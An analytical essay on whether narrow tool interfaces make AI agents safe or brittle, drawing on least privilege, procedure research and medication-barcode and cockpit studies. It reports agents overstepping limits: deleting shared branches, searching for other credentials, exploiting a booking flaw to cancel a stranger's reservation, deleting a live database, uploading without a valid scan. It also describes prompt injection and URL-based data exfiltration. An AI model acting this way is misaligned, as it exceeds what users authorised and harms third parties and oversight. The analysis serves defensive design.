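# When narrow task interfaces make AI agents brittle rather than safe

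## What is a narrow task interface, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text. Software around it finds requests in that text, such as opening a file or sending a message, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as more text. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, proposes an action, passes it through a check, and executes it. Executing the action changes the outside world and the agent's memory, and the cycle begins again.

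A narrow task interface is a set of tools, inputs and steps that designers have limited to what they expect one task to need. A tool is one operation that the agent may call. The agent interacts with the world only through its tools, so whoever chooses them decides which actions are possible. Designers use the term "affordance" for each action that an interface makes possible.

Government security agencies recommend the practice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

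### What narrowing guards against

A chatbot that makes a mistake produces a bad paragraph. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same mistake has effects outside the conversation once the model can write to a database or run code.

Many such mistakes happen without an attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples from an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. In a third case, the agent had not misunderstood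 the request, but after a login error it began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and finds it hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorized.

Attackers can also steer an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys them. Natanzi and Tang call the attack indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, web page, email or tool result rather than in what the user types. In an example from the Australian guidance, a phishing email tells an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. Narrowing the interface helps even if nobody detects the attack, because an agent that has no way to download files cannot download malware.

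Checking an agent's actions helps some models more than others. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's recent models, the rate was 0.09% without checks and zero with them. Anthropic commissioned the tests, so the gap between the two companies deserves some caution, but the checks lowered the rate for both.

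Some actions also cannot be undone, so reviewing them afterward is too late. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a full fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Later, when the man wanted a better position on a waiting list, the assistant discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the man had not explicitly approved this step and that the agent could not reverse it.

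The last reason for a narrow interface is that it makes auditing easier. The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, and starts approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. If the agent had fewer permissions, investigators would have fewer places to look.

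### Least privilege

The principle behind narrow task interfaces, least privilege, is older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes it among eight design principles for protecting stored information. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The tutorial's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

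Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so a designer's oversight tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during recovery from a fault. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard any of their eight principles as absolute and thought they served best as warnings of where a design might have trouble.

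Least privilege is easiest to apply to a conventional program, because a designer can read the code to work out what the program needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the designer has to guess what it will need. Human users, whom the 1975 rule also covers, pose the same problem. Security practitioners have mostly responded by extending the principle. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy required for a safe, bounded task.

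### How designers narrow an agent

The simplest way to narrow an agent's interface is to give it a short list of tools. Xu describes builders who give an agent a handful of standard actions (search, retrieve, execute, commit, ask for clarification) and enforce an allow list. By contrast, the Australian guidance mentions an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Even a list with one item can grant broad access. An agent allowed to run only the Python interpreter can do almost anything the computer can, which is why Claude Code sets such permissions aside when its automatic checks are on.

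Designers can also leave a tool in place and limit its inputs. A common way to steal data through an agent is to have it add private information to a web address on the attacker's server and fetch that address, which sends the information to the attacker. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* therefore opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or earlier search results, and not ones the model has composed. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, judged this effective against the usual attack but noted that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, which makes any address in that text permitted. Anthropic has since added a setting that excludes addresses found only in the results of the developer's own tools, and developers can restrict the tool to named sites. The rule also limits legitimate use, because the agent cannot simply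 correct an address the user mistyped and open it.

The main example in *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a workflow with a fixed order of steps. An agent has to upload a report to an outside service, but it must first scan the report for sensitive information and then check that it has authorization.

With approval prompts, an agent's proposed action runs only if a person accepts it. In its original mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to complete a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier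 blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with the classifier, but neither fact easily explains why refusals declined over a session.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach rather than which tools it has. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where a destructive command can do little damage and stolen data can't be sent out. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation.

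The Australian guidance recommends written rules, in the form of explicit "do-not-do" instructions, alongside harder constraints. The harder constraints are important because an instruction is just more text for the model to take into account, and unless software enforces it, nothing stops an action that contradicts it. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists a well-known case from 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

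### Prescribed paths and limits on effects

The upload task shows a difference that cuts across these methods. Designers can express its security requirement in two ways.

The requirement can be written as a prescribed path or as a limit on effects. If it prescribes a path, the agent must call the scanner, the authorization check and the upload tool in that order. A limit on effects instead lets the agent take any steps, provided that two conditions hold before an upload goes through. A valid scan must cover the file's present contents, and a valid authorization must cover this file and this destination.

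The two versions usually produce the same behaviour. But suppose the agent scans the report, gets authorization, corrects a figure and then uploads the report. It has called every required tool in the required order, yet the version it uploaded was never scanned. A limit on effects would have caught this, because the scan applied only to the earlier contents. An agent can also achieve the intended protection without using the required tool. Ma and colleagues describe an editing task that requires a backup before any change. If the backup service fails, an ordinary copying utility protects the original equally well, as long as the agent makes the copy before editing. If it edits first, it uses the same two operations and produces a file that looks like a backup, but the original text is lost.

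Ma and colleagues write the limit in set notation. Let *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) be the obligations that a trusted policy *P* attaches to action *a* when the system is in state *s*, and let *E* be the evidence collected so far. The obligations still outstanding are

*U* = { *o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : *E* does not validly establish *o* in state *s* }

and the action may proceed only when *U* is empty. No particular scanner appears in the formula. If a scanner fails, the obligation to scan stays in *U* until some acceptable evidence discharges it.

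A limit on effects can still be strict. If no other scanner exists, or somebody has withdrawn the authorization, *U* never empties and the agent has to stop. Such a limit is also harder to build, because someone must state the condition in terms that software can test and place the test on every route to the effect, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation again. If the agent has two upload tools and only one checks for a scan, the limit offers little protection. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend to tools outside the check.

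Real restrictions often mix the two forms. A sandbox with no network connection limits effects, whatever path the agent takes. The web fetch rule is meant to stop data from leaving the system, but it uses where an address came from as a proxy, so it also blocks the harmless correction of a typo. An approval prompt appears at the right moment, just before the effect, and leaves the user to judge whether to allow it.

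### When the scanner goes down

If the scanning service stops responding, the prescribed path has no step for handling the failure. The task halts at its first step if software enforces the order, but if the order exists only as instructions, the agent may wait, stop and tell the user, or leave the path. In some of Ma and colleagues' trials, agents went on to the upload without a valid scan.

A brittle system performs well under the conditions its designers foresaw and fails suddenly just outside them. The upload workflow is brittle because it works every day except when the scanner is down. It lacks adaptive capacity, the ability to change how it works when the situation departs from the plan. *Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, treats this ability as the main attraction of agents. In the essay's account, agents try another tool when one fails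 and look elsewhere when data is missing, within the boundaries people have set.

A workaround is an unapproved route to a goal, taken when the approved one is closed or takes too much time or effort. The behaviour that GitHub Next praises can lead to workarounds. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude Code tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and only an automatic check stopped it. Resilience engineering, the branch of safety science that studies how people and systems adapt to surprise, deals with the same tension in human work, where people must follow procedures but also cope with situations the procedures don't fit.

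Restrictions can also lead an agent's users to work around them. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The prompts still existed, but some of the risk they were meant to contain had moved into sessions without them. A narrow interface may stop a harmful action, or it may only shift the harm to a different tool or a time with less oversight.

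## Why can rules written in advance not cover all the work?

The designer of a narrow interface has to decide in advance what a task will require. People who write procedures for pilots, nurses and mechanics have the same problem, and safety researchers have long disagreed about how much of the work such procedures can cover.

### Two models of procedures

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes two models, usually unstated, that guide how organisations think about procedures. In the rule-following model, a procedure is the best thought-out way to do a job and therefore the safest. People can apply it with little thought by running the checklist that matches the situation. In this model, safety comes from compliance, so organisations should improve safety by teaching procedures better and enforcing them.

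In the skilled-judgement model, a procedure is one resource among several. It cannot list every circumstance in which it applies, so someone has to judge whether it applies in a given case. Safety comes from people who are good at judging when and how to adapt procedures. The organisation's job is to find out why practice differs from the procedure and help people adapt procedures well.

Dekker illustrates this with the checklist airline crews run before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear and setting the flaps, and a computer could do them in a fixed order. Yet when Dekker wrote, no airliner had fully automated the checklist. Approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so the crew has to fit the items around them.

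Some evidence supports the rule-following model. A 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that researchers who start from accidents and look back for violations will always find some, and that violations precede safe outcomes about as often. If crews depart from procedure on 60% of all flights, about 60% of accident flights will include a departure even if departures do no harm. The objection weakens the study but doesn't show that departures are harmless. Testing that would require comparing how often crews depart from procedure on accident flights and on similar safe flights.

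Dekker also argues that following every rule can make the work impossible, which is why employees can use "working to rule" as a form of strike. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to fix several faults before the next flight, without the right parts. Their supervisors take a signature on the paperwork to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. Some dangerous work goes well with almost nothing written down. Crews on American aircraft carriers learned to handle new and heavier aircraft mostly by practising at sea, and the carriers have a remarkable safety record. This shows what a skilled crew can do with constant practice, but it doesn't show that written rules would have made the work less safe.

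*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found the same division. In the top-down view, rules are static, comprehensive limits on what operators may choose, and managers try to suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, operators are experts who build and adjust rules locally, and competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to varied conditions.

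*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces Hale and Borys's list of each paradigm's strengths and weaknesses. Top-down rules help novices, who haven't yet developed rules of their own, and let a regulator check for compliance. But managers who think this way tend to write rules once and then answer each exception with another rule. The bottom-up view uses what experienced workers know and allows for exceptions. Unwritten rules are hard to inspect or teach, though, and an outsider can't easily distinguish an expert's justified departure from a careless one.

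Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found both the benefits and this weakness in a Dutch air force squadron. In twelve interviews, they collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. In 22 of them, staff had developed an undocumented routine to cope, and 12 of these routines broke a rule or guideline. Most routines raised productivity. The researchers judged that four slightly increased the risk to safety or security and four reduced it. They found only one that anybody had tested for new risks. They had chosen the squadron because it seemed good at improvising, and they relied on its members' own accounts, so we can't infer from the study how often such routines go wrong elsewhere.

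Most workplaces seem to use both approaches. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues studied healthcare, construction and logistics in *The fog of work*, using interviews, focus groups and observation. Top-down rules were more common in controlled settings, while organisations in changeable settings gave expert workers the means to develop their own practices. Delivery drivers, for instance, combined formal training in lifting with tricks learned from colleagues, and asked for help with a heavy object only if someone was nearby and free.

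### Why adding rules does not close the gap

An organisation could respond to each gap by writing another rule. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, explain why this gets harder as the rules accumulate. They sort rules into three types by how much each leaves open. A goal rule sets only the result, such as a yearly limit on the mercury a factory releases. A process rule sets out how to arrive at the right behaviour, for example by assessing the risks before any new task. An action rule specifies the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a construction site.

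An organisation that relies more on action rules needs more of them to cover the same range of work, and each rule has more exceptions. Following an action rule may even be dangerous in some circumstances. Accidents that no rule covered tend to lead to new action rules, so the rule book expands to cover the last accident. After American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, headquarters sent out documents several inches thick to guarantee that it would never happen again. Even a rule requiring hard hats needs interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether it covers visitors or the site office.

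A prescribed path for an AI agent is a set of action rules, while a limit on effects is closer to a goal rule with a measurable result. Goal rules have fewer exceptions, but Hale and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide how to meet the goal, which requires time, motivation, competence and authority. Organisations therefore prefer action rules for emergencies, when there is little time to decide, but those rules help only if the people who wrote them foresaw the emergency.

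### The double bind

An operator may face a surprise that the procedure doesn't fit. Others will blame the operator for inflexibility if following the procedure leads to harm, or for breaking the rules if departing from it without fully understanding the situation does. Dekker calls this a double bind. The pilots of an airliner that crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 faced it when they had to choose between finishing their smoke checklists and descending at once.

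Dekker makes the argument in words, but a short calculation makes it more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the procedure does not fit the situation. Let *A* be the cost of adapting when the procedure was right, and *F* the cost of following it when it was wrong. If a correct choice costs nothing, following the procedure has an expected cost of *pF*, and adapting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Adapting is cheaper when

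(1 − *p*)*A* < *pF*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *F*).

With *A* = 1 and *F* = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so the operator should adapt once there is more than a one-in-five chance that the procedure doesn't fit. Suppose managers punish unnecessary departures, which raises *A* to 6 for the operator. The threshold rises to 0.6, or from odds of 1:4 to 3:2, so the evidence against the procedure has to be six times as strong before the operator acts. Collecting that evidence takes time, and Dekker notes that time may be scarce in the very cases that call for adapting.

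Punishment changes what the operator stands to lose but not the harm. If *p* is 0.5, following the procedure causes an expected harm of 2, and adapting causes 0.5. But with punishment, the operator loses 3 by adapting, so the operator follows the procedure even though it causes four times as much expected harm.

The formula also shows when strictness makes sense. If an unnecessary departure does serious damage (*A* = 4) and wrongly following the procedure only wastes some time (*F* = 1), the threshold is 0.8 even without punishment. Punishment may also correct operators who are too confident that they know better than the rule. If managers blamed rigid rule-following as heavily as departures, so that *A* and *F* rose by the same factor, the threshold wouldn't change.

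The calculation so far assumes that an operator who is right to depart from the procedure always finds something that works. Suppose the new action works with probability *s*, and that when it fails the harm is *F*, the same as if the operator had followed the procedure. The threshold becomes *A*/(*A* + *sF*). With the original values of *A* and *F*, an operator whose adaptations work half the time should wait until *p* passes 0.33 rather than 0.2. More skill therefore makes it reasonable to act earlier, and it reduces the harm when the operator does act. This fits Dekker's advice to improve people's skill at adapting instead of pushing them toward more compliance or more freedom. One airline researcher, for example, proposed teaching pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many.

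### Requisite variety

Willingness to adapt is of little use if the system allows no suitable action. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used a two-player game to prove a limit on what a given number of actions can achieve. One player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. The regulator aims for the same good outcome every time.

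Ashby assumes that one action never has the same outcome against two different disturbances. A regulator with *c* actions can then produce any one outcome against at most *c* disturbances, one for each action. If there are *r* disturbances, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses its actions.

With 12 disturbances and 4 permitted actions, the minimum number of outcomes is 3. The table below shows this best possible case. Each cell gives the disturbance that the column's action turns into the outcome on the left.

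| Outcome | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 |
| Degraded | Disturbance 5 | Disturbance 6 | Disturbance 7 | Disturbance 8 |
| Failed | Disturbance 9 | Disturbance 10 | Disturbance 11 | Disturbance 12 |

The top row has four cells, so it can hold only four disturbances. If only the safe outcome is acceptable, the regulator fails against eight of the twelve disturbances. It would need twelve actions to handle all twelve, though six could be enough if a degraded outcome is also acceptable.

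Ashby uses the word "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities, and measures it in logarithms. If *V*<sub>D</sub> is the variety of the disturbances, *V*<sub>R</sub> that of the regulator's actions and *V*<sub>O</sub> that of the outcomes, then

*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>.

This is the law of requisite variety, a theorem about the possible arrangements of a table. Ashby remarks that it "owes nothing to experiment", so no new machine could overturn it.

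Real jobs may not meet the assumption, and Ashby gives a weaker version of the law for those that don't. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*), and with *k* = 3 four actions might be enough for all twelve disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, therefore reject the popular form of the law, which holds that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

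An AI agent may have one action that works against many disturbances. If it can stop and hand the task to a person, a crashed scanner, an expired login and a damaged file all lead to much the same outcome, in which no file is uploaded and someone knows why. A short list of tools may then be enough, as long as stopping is acceptable, which it usually isn't for a pilot in the air.

Variety in Ashby's law is measured in actions rather than tools, so an agent with only a Python interpreter has enormous variety. The law sets a minimum, and exceeding it doesn't guarantee successful regulation. Heylighen and Joslyn go further and advise maximizing a system's internal variety to prepare it for anything. That doesn't follow from the law, because an additional action may produce no new safe outcome and several new harmful ones, which is why least privilege exists. More actions also don't help a regulator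 that can't tell disturbances apart. Ashby's example is a railway signalman in fog, who has all the usual signals but can't see where the trains are.

### Robust yet fragile

Ashby's game leaves out how common each disturbance is. Designers usually have some idea which ones to expect, and prepare for those. In 2000 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that tuning a system to expected stresses makes it fragile to unexpected events and to flaws in the design. Such systems are called "robust yet fragile".

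The idea comes from mathematical models. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (2002), each competing organism is a grid with some sites occupied and others empty. A disturbance strikes one site and removes every occupied site connected to it. The organism's fitness is the number of occupied sites that remain. Over many generations, mutation and selection produce grids with barriers of empty sites, which stop common disturbances from spreading far. But barriers take up space, so the fittest grids balance filling sites against protecting them.

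Firebreaks in a forest do the same job, and a made-up example shows how the fragility arises. Suppose a forest has 900 trees in the north and 900 in the south, 90% of fires start in the north, and each fire burns the whole plot it starts in. The owner has enough firebreaks to divide the forest into twelve plots. The best design has nine plots of 100 trees in the north and three plots of 300 in the south. An average fire then burns 120 trees, compared with 150 if the plots were equal in size. If the climate changes and 90% of fires start in the south, an average fire burns 280 trees under this design, but still 150 with equal plots.

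The result assumes a fixed number of firebreaks. With twice as many, divided in the same proportions, the forest would lose only 140 trees per fire even after the change. So one can prove the trade-off for a particular model with a particular budget, but saying that every organism and every technology must obey it is a generalization. Discover (2007) reports that Doyle makes this broader claim, that tuning any system for one set of conditions makes it fragile under others, with Doyle's own body, trained for triathlons, as an example.

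Alderson and Doyle (2010) add in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that the parts that make a system robust can also create new fragility. For example, the compulsory scan in the upload workflow guards against leaks but can halt the task when the scan fails.

### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, has tried to build a general theory of what happens when events go beyond a system's preparations. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), Woods uses "resilience" to mean the ability to stretch further when a surprise pushes a system to the edge of what it can already handle. Woods calls this ability graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness. It differs from two common meanings of resilience, recovering after a shock and being robust enough to absorb a wider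 range of shocks.

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Woods draws ten statements, called "proto-theorems", from these assumptions. Any unit, such as a person, a team or a company, can adapt only to a limited range of situations, and events outside that range will occur. The unit therefore needs a way to extend its range before it runs out of "capacity for maneuver", the room it has left to respond. It can't always do this alone, so it depends on its neighbours, who may share their own capacity or protect it at the unit's expense. The remaining statements are mostly about limited knowledge. Each unit sees the situation from one position and usually misjudges how much it can handle.

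In the upload task, an agent whose scanner fails has no capacity for maneuver left unless it can call on a colleague or a second scanning service. This is a useful way to look at an interface, but the evidence for the theory as a whole is thin. In *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) describe their study as a first attempt to test it. They studied the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels that the operators withdrew in January 2013, less than two months after it entered service. They broke the theory's ten statements into 24 patterns, looked for each in reports and other project records, and found 21.

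The score is less impressive than it looks. The three patterns that Moerman and colleagues did not find are the most distinctive parts of the theory: capacity for maneuver as a quantity, risk as a function of how much of it remains, and the difference between everyday capacity and the kind a system needs near its limits. They counted the pattern of managing the risk of running out of capacity as found, but their note on it describes traditional risk management, which they say does not reflect the theory's idea. They acknowledge that one researcher did all the coding, that they considered no rival theory, and that capacity for maneuver cannot yet be measured. They also picked the train because it was a failure, so the study can't show whether successful projects look different.

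In *Risks Out-of-Control*, a set of slides about AI agents, Woods (2025) now refers to "foundational theorems" and cites a mathematical demonstration in flight-deck automation. Such a demonstration can show that the idea works in one control system, but it doesn't make the ten statements theorems in the sense that Ashby's law is one, because nobody has defined their terms precisely enough to deduce them. They are generalizations from cases, and some are hard to refute. For example, a decade without surprises wouldn't contradict the claim that surprises will keep occurring. Other safety researchers have complained that the field's theorists seldom turn their broad ideas into testable models.

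Dekker's two models also generalize from cases, but the claim about punishment is easier to test. An experimenter could raise the penalty for unnecessary departures from a procedure and measure how much longer operators keep following it after it stops fitting the situation.

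## Do tight procedures make skilled workers safer or push them into workarounds?

Barcode scanning of hospital medicines is a good test case for tight procedures, because researchers have measured both the errors it prevents and the ways nurses get around it. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the order. If the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason. Nurses can also override the system when a barcode won't scan.

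### How nurses get around the scanner

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied two widely used barcode systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and attended meetings about the scanners. They also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

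The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, nurses skip a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they do the steps out of order, recording a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, they carry out a step differently or add a new one. For example, some nurses made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorframes, carts or supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan a barcode without going to the bedside. The computer then recorded a normal scan, although nobody had confirmed who was about to receive the drug.

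Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient scans. These figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds. A nurse who scans a copied barcode on a doorframe doesn't need an override, so the override logs leave out some of the most worrying cases. Many overrides also involved correct doses. For example, the pharmacy might send two 20-mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40-mg tablet.

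The system also caught mistakes. Over a year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, or about 2,000 a month. In the month of logs that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the system almost 38,000 times, or about 19 times for each mistake it seems to have stopped. With that many false obstacles, a nurse could easily mistake a real warning for another false one.

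### Fewer errors despite the workarounds

Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm to patients. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon and colleagues (2010) compared error rates at an academic medical centre that was introducing scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give about 14,000 doses, some on units that already had the system and some on units that did not. Errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it, a fall of 41%. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

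The hospital did not assign units to the system at random, so other improvements may have contributed. Nurses may also have scanned more carefully with an observer present. But direct observation is better than counting the errors that staff report. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a literature review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one.

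Some of the improvement at Poon's hospital came from removing an opportunity for error rather than adding a check on nurses. Copying mistakes, which had affected 6.1% of orders, disappeared because the electronic record made copying unnecessary.

A simple calculation shows how scanning can reduce errors even if nurses often bypass it. Let *u* be the share of doses that bypass the scanner, *e*<sub>s</sub> the error rate for scanned doses and *e*<sub>b</sub> the error rate for bypassed doses. The overall error rate is

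*e* = (1 − *u*)*e*<sub>s</sub> + *u* *e*<sub>b</sub>.

Workarounds would have to be very error-prone to cancel the scanner's benefit. Suppose the nurses in Poon's study bypassed the scanner for 10% of doses, close to the override rate in Koppel's. If those doses kept the old error rate of 11.5%, the scanned doses must have had an error rate of about 6.3% to produce the overall rate of 6.8%. More than half of the bypassed doses would then have to contain an error to bring the overall rate back to 11.5%. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different hospitals.

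The average benefit can hide patients who get little protection, because nurses may skip scanning mostly in emergencies or with agitated patients. Doses given without scanning could even become riskier than before the hospital bought scanners, because some nurses in Koppel's study had come to rely on the alarm and no longer checked the label by eye. The benefit also varies by ward. Helmons (2009) found that after scanning was introduced, errors other than wrong timing fell on general medical and surgical units but not in intensive care.

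A Dutch team tested more directly whether workarounds are associated with errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how observers collected the data in four general hospitals from 2014 to 2016, without telling nurses the real purpose. In 2018 the team reported that nurses used a workaround for well over half of the doses, and that the odds of an error were about three times as high for those doses as for the others. The team adjusted for other factors, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a workaround from the effect of whatever prompted it, such as a missing drug or a rushed shift, which can also cause errors.

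Better equipment has not eliminated the problem. An observational study by Mulac and colleagues, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), found that scanning problems were still widespread.

### The same checklist with different results

The evidence is mixed on whether the surgical safety checklist improves outcomes. The checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

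*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Between a group of about 3,700 patients before the change and a group of about 4,000 afterward, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

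Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found almost no improvement in deaths or complications after hospitals adopted checklists. They examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital's adoption. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

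The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths there, though it could have missed a reduction of up to about 20%. Its hospitals also started with fewer deaths and complications, so they had less to gain. Neither study compared its hospitals with others that kept working without a checklist, so the improvement in the first study may partly reflect other changes.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Haynes and colleagues had a local team train staff at each hospital, and the share of patients who received all six of the safety measures they tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and the hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. Those reports don't show whether teams discussed each item or just ticked the boxes. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so box-ticking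 is a plausible but unproven explanation for their result.

### Deliberate non-compliance in the cockpit

Dekker's objection to the 1987 accident study implies that nobody can tell whether violations cause accidents without knowing how common they are on safe flights. Helmreich (2000) points out in *On error management* that incident reports can't provide base rates because pilots file them voluntarily. Airlines now collect this data through line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

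*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. Crews deliberately departed from procedure at least once on 49% of flights. Common examples were running a checklist from memory and leaving out a required altitude call.

The auditors classed only about 20% of these departures as "mismanaged", meaning they had a bad outcome, such as a further error. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) analysed 700 newer observations from the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command. Crews deliberately broke procedure on 40% of flights and mismanaged such a departure on 10% of flights, but this rarely left the aircraft in an undesired state, with a smaller safety margin.

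The audits also contain evidence for the opposite view. Flights with no deliberate departures from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Harder flights don't seem to explain the difference, since all three groups faced about the same number of threats, such as bad weather or difficult instructions from air traffic control. Helmreich found a smaller difference in earlier audits, in which crews that violated procedures were 1.4 times as likely to make other kinds of error.

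Deliberately breaking one rule might disrupt the crew's work and cause further mistakes, or careless crews might break more rules and also make more mistakes. The way observers classify these events probably adds to the correlation. Observers can't know what pilots intend, so when a crew misses the same call four or five times, the observers record one deliberate departure. A crew that makes many mistakes is therefore more likely to count as deliberately non-compliant.

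Some strict rules appear to make flying safer. About 4% of the audited flights had an unstable approach, in which the aircraft was too fast, descending too quickly or out of position shortly before landing. Some airlines kept this below 1%. They typically required aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet, which gave crews more time to correct their speed, and they talked to pilots afterward about approaches that went wrong. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) mentions a change in approach procedures that reduced unstable approaches by 70%.

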